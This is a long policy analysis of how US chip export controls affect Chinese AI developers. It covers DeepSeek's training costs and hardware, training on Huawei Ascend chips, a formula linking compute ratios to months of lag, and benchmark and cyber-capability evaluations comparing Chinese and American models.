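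DeepSeek later calculated how much link speed a chip needs to keep communication from slowing its computation. For the expert layers of V4-Pro, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives a figure of one byte per second for every 6,144 operations per second. At its 8-bit peak of 296 trillion operations per second, an H20 would need about 48 gigabytes per second, which a single fast network card can supply. An H800 at its peak would need about 320. Chips run well below their peaks in practice, so the real requirements are lower. A limit on link speed does little to slow a chip whose arithmetic is already slow.

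### Hunyuan-Large and the claim that controls are futile

*Whack-a-Chip*, a November 2024 paper by Gupta and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, argues the "futility" of controls that target hardware. Its case centers on Hunyuan-Large, a mixture-of-experts model that Tencent had released that month along with its training code. The researchers examined whether the code alone would reveal which chips Tencent had used.

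The scripts narrow the possible hardware to a short list of modern Nvidia data-centre chips. They call a communication library that works only with Nvidia chips, which rules out AMD. They use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that Nvidia chips have supported for training only since the A100's generation. They also switch on direct data exchange between chips in different servers, which Nvidia officially allows only on data-centre products. This excludes gaming cards.

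The method can go no further, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, because nothing in the code distinguishes an H20 from an A100 or an H100. The difference matters for export controls because Nvidia could freely sell the H20 to China at the time but needed a licence for the other two. The evidence for the H20 is a sentence in the project's README file, where Tencent names the chip. Tencent also had access to controlled chips. It had named the A100 in the documentation of an image model that May, and a research team connected to the company reported using eight H100s for a video model. The README may well be accurate, but it is Tencent's own account, and Tencent had good reason to name the legal chip.

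Even if Tencent's account is right, the example gives little indication of how much the controls hindered the company. *Whack-a-Chip* gives neither the number of H20s nor the length of the training run. It also puts the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance, citing a press report. By TPP the H20 has 15%, so a company would need almost seven of them to match one H100's peak arithmetic. The paper compares Hunyuan-Large only with open-weight models, which anyone may download, including Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V2. Tencent had matched the best of those, but the comparison leaves out the strongest closed models of the time.

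Much of the rest of their argument concerns stockpiles, smuggling and rented chips. These are ways around the rules, so they bear more on how well Washington enforces the controls than on whether a chip shortage would matter if enforcement worked. Towards the end they also make a milder claim, that tighter limits would be "insufficient" to hold back Chinese AI, which is much easier to defend than "futile". Hunyuan-Large is good evidence that a company can train a strong model on chips below the limit, but the company might still have trained a better one, or trained it sooner, on H100s.

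Chinese AI companies have given differing accounts of how much the chip shortage limits them. Gradient Flow's *Why AI Efficiency Outruns Hardware Shortages* reports that Tencent's president told investors in May 2025 that the company had enough high-end chips for several more training cycles, thanks to software that got more out of smaller clusters. An executive speaking to investors has reason to be reassuring, though, and "several more" cycles implies that the stock will run out. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying in 2024 that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Zhao and colleagues, who work at DeepSeek, report that the company designed a network that could connect 16,384 chips but installed just over 2,000 "due to policy and regulatory constraints".

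### What DeepSeek's cost figures include

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s and 14.8 trillion tokens of text. The V3 technical report gives the training time in GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour) and estimates the cost by assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on V3 and released it in January 2025. It published the same kind of figures for R1 in the later version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

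| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: trial model trained only by reinforcement learning (R1-Zero) | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating example answers | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: final training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

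The first three rows add up to $5.576 million, which is the rent DeepSeek would have paid for the final training run, though the figure became famous as the price of V3. The technical report says the sum leaves out earlier research and test runs on designs, algorithms and data. It also leaves out staff costs and the price of buying a cluster. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* notes that outside estimates for the whole project range from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million.

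The R1 figure is also easy to misread. A CTV News headline gave $294,000 as the cost of DeepSeek's "hit AI model", but this sum covers only the reasoning stage. DeepSeek built R1 from the finished V3 model, so Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* adds the roughly $6 million for that base model.

The V3 figure is believable within its narrow meaning. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas to V3's published design and predicted about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the 2.8 million reported. It concluded that DeepSeek had followed the known relation between a model's size and its cost. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours on the H100, 11 times as many as V3. The two models trained on similar amounts of text, but Llama needs nearly ten times as many operations per token, so V3's mixture-of-experts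 design accounts for most of the difference.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, chips that BIS has banned since October 2023. V3 therefore shows how much the 2022 rule allowed, though people often cite it as proof that chip controls failed. To match the peak arithmetic speed of those H800s, DeepSeek would have needed about 13,700 H20s.

DeepSeek's account of its chips is also disputed. US officials told Reuters in June 2025 that the company had obtained "large volumes" of H100s after the controls began, as CTV News reports. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. That September, when *Nature* published the R1 paper, DeepSeek acknowledged for the first time that it also owned A100s, and said it had used them for preparatory experiments on a smaller model.

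### DeepSeek V4 and training on Huawei chips

DeepSeek published a preview of V4 in April 2026, in two sizes. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them for each token, while V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. DeepSeek trained Pro on 33 trillion tokens and Flash on 32 trillion. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active weight per token, which gives about 9.7 × 10^24 operations for Pro and 3.3 × 10^24 for V3. DeepSeek used part of the computation it saved per token to train a bigger model. At the speed of the V3 run, 2,048 H800s would have needed more than five months to pretrain Pro.

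Much of the new engineering is meant to make the model cheaper to run. When working with a million tokens of text, Pro needs 27% as many operations per token as DeepSeek's previous model, and its cache of intermediate results takes up 10% as much memory. DeepSeek also stores the experts' weights as 4-bit numbers. It says this does not make the model run faster on existing chips, so the benefit is in memory.

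DeepSeek tested one of its methods for overlapping data transfer with calculation on both Nvidia chips and Huawei's Ascend processors, the main Chinese alternative. The method ran ordinary inference 1.5 to 1.73 times faster than a strong conventional version. It is less clear how much DeepSeek relied on Ascend chips to train V4. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek said it had used them. But The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, which cites Reuters, attributes the statement to Huawei, limits it to part of Flash's training, and adds that DeepSeek did not say whether it had also used Nvidia chips. Quartz (2026) also describes the split between the two as unknown. The narrower account is safer to rely on, and if it is right, nobody has shown that DeepSeek pretrained its largest model on Chinese hardware.

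In June 2026 the Shenzhen government announced that a team led by Huawei had post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-weight model on about 1,000 Ascend 910C chips (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). DeepSeek had already pretrained the model. The team's run shows that Ascend chips can hold and update a model of that size, but pretraining one takes far more computation. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, wrote at the time that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded with inference but were still struggling with training.

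Others have trained models entirely on Ascend chips. In January 2026 China Telecom, a state-owned phone company, released TeleChat3, whose largest version has 105 billion weights, 4.7 billion of them active. The company trained it on 15 trillion tokens, using only Ascend 910B chips. By the same rule of thumb, this took about an eighth of V3's pretraining compute. RCR Wireless' *China Telecom built its own AI models with home-grown hardware* (2026) points out that the company gave no figures for efficiency or hardware failures.

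In November China Telecom followed with Xing4.1-Preview, which has 285 billion weights, about 17 billion of them active. Faisal (2026), in *China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips*, reports that the pretraining used 8,192 Ascend 910C chips and Huawei's programming framework, MindSpore, instead of Nvidia's software. That is four times as many chips as DeepSeek used for V3, for a model with less than half as many active weights. The reason may be weaker chips, a shorter run or more text, and the number of chips alone is not enough to tell which. The developers also redesigned the model to suit the 910C, according to Radar Digital's *China Telecom trains 285B AI with Huawei chips* (2026), much as DeepSeek had designed V3 around the H800.

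Huawei's chips calculate much more slowly than Nvidia's, though the gap is smaller than some comparisons suggest. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* lists the Ascend 950DT, due in late 2026, at 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second and Nvidia's H200 at 4,000. The H200 figure assumes the sparsity shortcut that BIS leaves out of its score. Without it the H200 reaches 1,979, so if Huawei's number is for dense calculation, the Ascend chip is about half as fast. The Ascend's links, at 2 terabytes per second, are more than twice as fast as the H200's and far faster than DeepSeek's formula requires. Huawei compensates for its slower chips by connecting very large numbers of them, which uses more electricity.

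Gupta and colleagues predicted in 2024 that software would be the biggest obstacle for Chinese chips, and developers' reports from 2026 largely support this. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) describes a model for understanding and generating images that was trained and now runs entirely on Ascend. A translation layer redirected the code's calls to Nvidia's system, so the developers did not have to rewrite each one. But they had to rebuild the mixture-of-experts routine, which existed only for Nvidia-style chips, and parts of the image decoder, which depended on a library that Ascend lacks. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) reports a similar problem in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. The Ascend version is a separate codebase that supports only some of the features available on Nvidia chips, and the supported features vary by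 release.

Huawei is trying to spare other developers this work. TechNode's *Huawei open-sources openPangu-2.0 pretraining, SFT and RL code* (2026) reports that the company released the pretraining and post-training code of its openPangu-2.0 model in September. The halt in Nvidia's H200 shipments gives Chinese companies another reason to switch to domestic chips, at least for inference. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, quotes an analyst who expects a long halt to speed up the move, and notes that the Ascend version of vLLM already lists V4-Pro as a supported model.

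## Why cheaper training does not cancel an advantage in computing power

DeepSeek published the techniques that made V3 cheap to train, so American companies can use them too, on far larger clusters. This is the main reply to the argument that efficient software makes chip controls ineffective. A new method that lets a developer with 2,000 chips match last year's best model lets one with 20,000 chips train a much better model.

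### The access effect and the performance effect

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown worked this out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They describe training as two conversions. Money buys operations, at a rate that depends on the price and speed of chips, and operations produce performance, at a rate that depends on the algorithms:

performance = f_a(f_h(spending))

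The function f_h stands for the hardware and f_a for the algorithms. As both improve over time, a given level of performance gets cheaper, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. For example, training a program to label photographs with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A given budget also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect.

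Cheaper training spreads capabilities to more developers without changing which developers are ahead. If a capability lies just beyond what any developer can afford, one round of improvements brings it within reach of the biggest spender. Another round brings it within reach of a mid-sized company, and eventually a group of hobbyists can afford it too. But each round also lets the biggest spender develop more advanced capabilities, so by the time the hobbyists catch up to the first one, the biggest spender has others that nobody else has.

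The example assumes that budgets are constant, that everyone gets each improvement immediately and that developers use only models they have trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues then drop these assumptions. The largest developers have raised their spending fastest and have become secretive, and both changes widen their lead. OpenAI, for example, described the design and data of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4 in 2023. The lead narrows when developers release their model weights or spies steal them.

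Chip controls directly affect only f_h. They make operations scarcer and more expensive for a Chinese company but do not stop it from using better algorithms.

### How long the lag is

The argument can be put as a formula. Let the leader's effective compute today be E, growing g-fold a year. A follower has 1/R of the leader's chips and uses the same algorithms, so its effective compute is E / R and also grows g-fold a year. The leader was at the follower's present level L years ago, when its own effective compute was E / g^L. Therefore

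E / R = E / g^L

which gives g^L = R, or

L = ln R / ln g

If physical compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows by a factor of g = 15 a year. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute is then ln 10 / ln 15 = 0.85 years behind, or about ten months.

This is much shorter than the 2.1 years that a developer with a fixed budget and a tenfold shortage of compute needs to match today's best model, because that developer gains only from efficiency, which improves threefold a year. In the lag formula, both the follower and the leader also increase their compute fivefold every year. If the follower's compute stayed fixed while the leader's kept growing, R would grow fivefold a year and the lag would lengthen by about seven months a year. After 2.1 years the lag would be 2.1 years, because the follower would have just reached the model the leader has today.

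Efficiency cancels out of the ratio of the two developers' effective compute and appears only in g. Faster software progress therefore shortens the lag in months, but the leader still has R times as much effective compute. The table gives the lag for several values.

| Leader's advantage (R) | Compute 5×, efficiency 3× a year | Compute 5×, efficiency 10× a year | Compute constant for both, efficiency 3× a year |
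|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 12 |
| 5 | 7 | 5 | 18 |
| 10 | 10 | 7 | 25 |
| 100 | 20 | 14 | 50 |

The right value of R depends on whether one compares countries or companies. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, a ratio of about three before adjusting for chip quality. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimated that the United States had 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China 15%, a ratio of five. It put DeepSeek's share of the world total at barely 1%. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so the ratio between OpenAI and DeepSeek may be ten or more, although the estimates are for different dates.

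A government can change the ratio of compute between companies without obtaining any new chips. AI Futures Project imagines China putting two-thirds of its chips into one national project, which would have 10% of the world's compute, while the leading American project has 15% to 20%. The ratio, R, would then be between 1.5 and 2, and the formula gives a lag of only two or three months. AI Futures Project itself forecast a lag of three to six months.

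The formula can also be used to estimate how much of the lag comes from the controls. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the lags caused by higher prices and lower spending can be calculated separately and added. AI Futures Project estimates that compute costs Chinese companies about 60% more than it would without the controls, and cites reports that they spent about a quarter as much on AI chips in 2025 as American companies did. Together these produce a 6.4-fold gap in computing power and a lag of about eight months, two from the higher price and six from the lower spending. The two-month figure probably understates the effect of the controls, since a company that cannot get the chips it wants may spend less for that reason.

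The real lag can be longer or shorter than the formula predicts. The formula assumes that the follower learns each method as soon as the leader does, but secrecy would lengthen the lag. It assumes that a method helps small and large training runs equally, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, so a follower gains less from the same method. It also assumes that the two developers have equally good staff and data and devote the same share of their compute to their biggest training run. A follower that devotes a larger share than the leader will be closer behind than predicted.

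### Compute for finding better methods

Most of the compute that AI companies use for development goes to work other than final training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which 9.6% went to the final runs of models it released. The rest went to trial runs at various sizes, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. The share for final runs was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. These are shares of spending, and the shares of computing operations may differ because experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* reports that OpenAI's spending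 on research and development compute was on track to reach about $9 billion in 2025, even though GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's.

A follower might avoid much of the cost of experiments by learning which ones worked. Z.ai spent $216 million on compute for research and development over a year, about one twenty-third of OpenAI's figure, which by the formula puts it 14 months behind. If Z.ai could skip every experiment and spend the whole sum on final runs, it would only have to match the $480 million that OpenAI spent on those, and the lag would be under four months. Denain and Wu looked for signs of such savings, which should lead followers to devote a larger share of their spending to final runs than the leader does. MiniMax does, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's share also falls to about 12% without its video models, whose cost is uncertain. Data from three companies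 are too few to show whether followers save in this way.

Experiments may need little computing power. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pretraining techniques that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3, and estimated how much compute went into the paper that introduced each one. The Transformer was developed on a single machine with eight chips. A quarter of the techniques needed almost no computation because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though testing them could still take a large cluster. A limit of eight H100s per research team would have ruled out only about half of the techniques. Barnett concludes that chip controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries.

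The catalogue counts only the published experiments for successful ideas. It leaves out failed attempts, later tests of whether a technique still helps in a huge model, and everything closed companies keep private. Barnett acknowledges these gaps and also finds that the computation used per technique has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth and the growth in hardware both continue, the typical technique will need around 1,000 H100s by 2028. That is half as many chips as DeepSeek used to train V3, so a large Chinese company could run any one such project. A shortage would hurt its ability to run many at once, most of which fail.

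A shortage of computing power would also make it harder to develop ideas that look poor in small tests and pay off only at scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* reports training small language models at two sizes with different techniques. Combining techniques that help at any size cut the compute needed by a factor of up to 3.5. Techniques designed for large models made the smaller models worse and matched the standard design only as size increased.

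Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, go further and treat experimental compute as the only input to algorithmic progress. In their model, the growth rate of efficiency settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental compute. If compute grows half as fast, so does capability, which they measure by the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete. Under OpenAI's spending plans, in which growth slows after about 2028, their forecast for agents that succeed half the time at month-long tasks moves from 2029 to 2033. A follower whose compute stopped growing would see its efficiency gains fade, and the 2.1-year estimate would be too optimistic unless the follower could copy other developers. As a check, they showed that task length rises steadily with training compute in two families of models. This supports the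 model's assumption about training compute but does not test whether experiments alone drive algorithmic progress.

Skilled researchers could perhaps make up for running fewer experiments by choosing them better. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tried to measure this using the wages, staff numbers and compute of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. It estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 if labour can readily replace compute and 0 if the two are useful only in fixed proportions. The estimate was 2.58 when compute was counted in operations, but indistinguishable from 0 when it was counted in experiments close to the size of the company's largest models.

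So the same data support opposite conclusions about whether China's many engineers can offset its shortage of chips. The data are also poor, with only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. AI Futures Project concludes that compute matters more. In its model, multiplying the number of top researchers by 1,000 speeds up progress only 25-fold, so a Chinese advantage of two to four times in talent would make little difference. That result depends on the project's assumptions about how much compute limits research.

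### Compute for running models

Running a finished model also takes compute, and a company with more of it can get more and better work from the model. A reasoning model gives better answers when it can work for longer. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that giving models more time to reason brought particularly large gains on difficult problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. Somala points out that agents, which act on their own through software tools, need compute for as long as they work. AI systems that do AI research need compute both for their own reasoning and for the experiments they propose.

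For quantity the arithmetic is simple. Whitfill and Wu write the number of copies of a model that a company can run as

copies = A × K / c

where A is the quality of the algorithms, K the compute available for inference and c the compute one copy needs. If two companies run the same model with the same software, A and c are equal, and the company with ten times the compute runs ten times as many copies. Better software raises the number for both and leaves the ratio at ten. Waiting does not help the follower here, as it does in training, because what counts is how many copies each side runs at the same moment.

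RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) mainly argues for chip controls on the grounds that China could match the best American models and still have far fewer AI workers to put to use. RAND estimates that it might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s, with higher electricity use and more difficult engineering. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* adds that a shortage of inference compute would also slow research if capable models need plenty of it to improve algorithms.

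Leading companies are spending more on compute even though each level of capability is getting cheaper to train and run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. This demand for compute is also why the H20, a chip better suited to running models than to training them, was such a large gap in the controls.

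### Where a lead in compute counts for less

A lead in compute gives little protection against harms that need only a fixed level of capability. A model good enough to help someone break into a hospital's network is just as dangerous when a better model exists elsewhere. Some dangerous models may be small from the start. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists specialised models that need little compute, including military ones, among the limits of any chip-based policy. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the training compute of GPT-3, released the same year. Pilz and colleagues think similar tools could help someone develop biological weapons.

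Users also don't have to train the model themselves. In *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, Epoch AI expects any capability that appears at the frontier to be widely available within a year, through open models that run on a personal computer. In such cases, the leader's advantage is time to prepare. Pilz and colleagues suggest using the stronger models for defence, for example to find security flaws before weaker models can exploit them. This may not work in biology, where a stronger model might still fail to find a cure for a disease that a weaker one helped to create. The controls' narrowest aim, denying AI to the Chinese military, faces the same problem wherever a weapon does not need a frontier model.

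A lead is also worth less where extra capability has stopped being useful. The lag formula requires only that more effective compute produces a better model, however small the improvement. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a ten-month lead at that task gains a company nothing. Followers catch up as leaders approach such a ceiling, though a small edge can still win in direct contests such as financial trading. General-purpose models had not reached a ceiling by February 2026, when Bengio and colleagues reported that larger initial training runs were still producing better models. They thought progress could slow or level off by 2030.

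The leader's methods and results may also spread so quickly that the follower hardly needs its own research. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that advances partly through its own work and partly by closing about a tenth of the remaining gap each month with what it picks up from the leader. In the main example, the follower is six months behind and owes 81% of its initial progress to the leader. If the leader halts, the follower takes 12 months to catch up, because there is less to pick up as the gap closes. Gan took the six and 12 months from an AI Futures Project scenario and chose the model's other numbers to fit them, so the 81% follows from those assumptions and is not a measurement. Compute still matters a great deal in this model, since a follower that is just as far behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months.

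## How far computing limits have held back Chinese developers

By the lag formula, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute is about ten months behind. In most 2026 tests, the best Chinese models were four to eight months behind the best American ones. A shortage of chips is only one possible cause of this gap, and about half of the compute that Chinese companies use may come from smuggled chips or rented data centres abroad.

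### Measured lag

In April the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It concluded that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier.

To get from scores to months, CAISI adapted item response theory, a method for marking examinations. Each model is a student with an unknown ability θ, each task is a question with an unknown difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

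p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, giving the five fields equal weight, and plots ability against release date. V4 Pro came out about level with OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier. V4 Pro scored 800 points, and GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, scored 1,260. A 400-point difference means ten times the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

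DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models only two months old. Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek picked the benchmarks in its own report, while CAISI fixed its list before seeing any results and included two tests that are not public, so their questions are unlikely to have been in a model's training data. One is a set of puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, and the other, PortBench, involves rewriting a program in a different programming language. The table gives some of CAISI's scores, in per cent, with those of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 from a later round.

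| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (not public) | 78 | 60 | 44 | 42 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private set) | 79 | 63 | 46 | no score |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software (public) | 81 | 79 | 74 | 75 |
| GPQA Diamond, science (public) | 96 | 91 | 90 | 91 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025, mathematics (public) | 100 | 92 | 97 | 99 |

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, rates it about as capable as GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025. The assessment gives no lag in months, but the release dates are six months apart. That lag appears to be two months shorter than V4 Pro's, though the evidence for an improvement is weak. GLM-5.2 did no better than V4 Pro on PortBench, and the July tests left out abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro had done poorly. In the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt that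 Z.ai supplied, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and notes that an independent index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis shows a steady gap where CAISI's chart shows a widening one. CAISI does belong to the same department as BIS, which writes the chip rules. But the dispute is over whether the gap is widening, and CAISI's estimate of its size, eight months, is close to what others have found. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, calculates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14.

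Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 16 July, looked at first like an exception. It beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the evaluator Arena's test of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). Some observers reacted strongly, as in Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

A week later, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a joint test of K3's hacking ability, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one part, models had to write attacks on V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 did not gain the ability to run arbitrary code on the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 tasks on average. In the other part, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated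 company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

The two institutes did not convert these results into a lag in months. They could run only some tests because of the way K3 was hosted, and K3's overall cyber score comes from the V8 tasks alone. The results show that a model can win a web design contest and still be well behind in other areas.

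AISI did estimate a lag for two older models, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it gave models five attempts at each of 70 hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 matched the best American models from four months before it, and V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, and V4 Pro did worse. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months in most of 2025. It gave less weight to the network results because it had few such networks, and thought it had slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its setup for them. But GLM-5.2 had not matched the two big jumps of April 2026, which came from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

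A lag in months can shrink while the difference in ability stays the same or grows. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average. On its index, that gap is about as large as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi put K3 at least four months behind the closed frontier, with a median guess of six, and wrote that the lag is now fewer months than before but each month brings more progress.

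Percentages are even harder to interpret. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put the performance gap at about 3%, the smallest on record. In CAISI's results, V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by three points on the mathematics test in the table and by 34 on PortBench. A small average gap may only mean that most of the tests have become too easy.

The latest figures do not show Chinese models closing the gap with American ones. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Artificial Analysis scored Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47 in November, and that Epoch AI placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5.

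The lag formula predicts a steady lag when one side has a constant multiple of the other's compute. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a lag of six to eight months corresponds to a disadvantage of roughly four to six times in effective compute. Sceptics of the controls draw a different lesson from the same numbers. *GLM-5.3* (2026), an Interconnects newsletter article on open models, calls it strange that American companies have so large a lead in resources and still "can't seem to pull away in capabilities".

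All these tests compare one copy of each model, usually at its highest effort setting. They cannot measure how many users or agents a company has enough chips to serve, and a shortage might limit that more than it limits the performance of a single copy.

### The chips China has and the chips it can make

No government or company publishes China's total compute. ChinaTalk, a newsletter that covers Chinese technology, tried to estimate it chip by chip. The unit is the H100-equivalent, which is a chip's peak speed at 8 bits divided by that of an H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives the following medians and 90% ranges.

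| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

That is about an eighth of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counts worldwide. The two largest uncertainties are smuggling and renting, because the people involved have little reason to report them. ChinaTalk raised its estimate of smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents because of a single news story about a plot by Supermicro executives to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China.

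A second ChinaTalk article worked backwards from the compute that Chinese companies would need to train their models and serve their users, and also reached about 2.8 million. The two writers did not compare notes until they had finished. Their agreement is only limited support for the figure, because the second writer admits to a good deal of guesswork and says both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

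Measuring computing power in H100-equivalents also undervalues the H20, because the unit ignores the chip's fast memory. The 1.5 million H20s that Chinese companies bought count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, a falling share that excludes smuggled chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024, which is about 14 times as much as all Chinese companies combined. With ChinaTalk's broader count of Chinese compute, the ratio is nearer five, but some chips are then counted on both sides because American cloud companies rent to Chinese customers.

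China's share of the world's compute will probably fall in 2026 because its factories add so little. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend processors this year, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the end of the range most favourable to Huawei. Nvidia alone would add more compute in a year than ChinaTalk's figure for the world total. To keep an eighth of the world's compute, China would have to add about 3 million H100-equivalents. The models that CAISI tested in the spring and summer were trained before most of this year's chips were in use, so their lag is little evidence of the effect of this gap in chip output.

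Estimates of Huawei's AI chip output have varied widely. In an October 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, the former State Department official Chris McGuire cited a Commerce Department figure of 200,000 chips for that year, while others expected millions. Epoch AI now puts the 2025 total at 800,000. The research firm SemiAnalysis had projected 805,000, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*, and explained that Huawei had stockpiled 2.9 million processor dies made by TSMC in Taiwan, in a breach of the controls. The figures may differ because the Commerce Department counted only what Chinese factories could make, while SemiAnalysis counted everything Huawei could assemble. If so, the official figure better indicates what China could make once the stockpile was gone.

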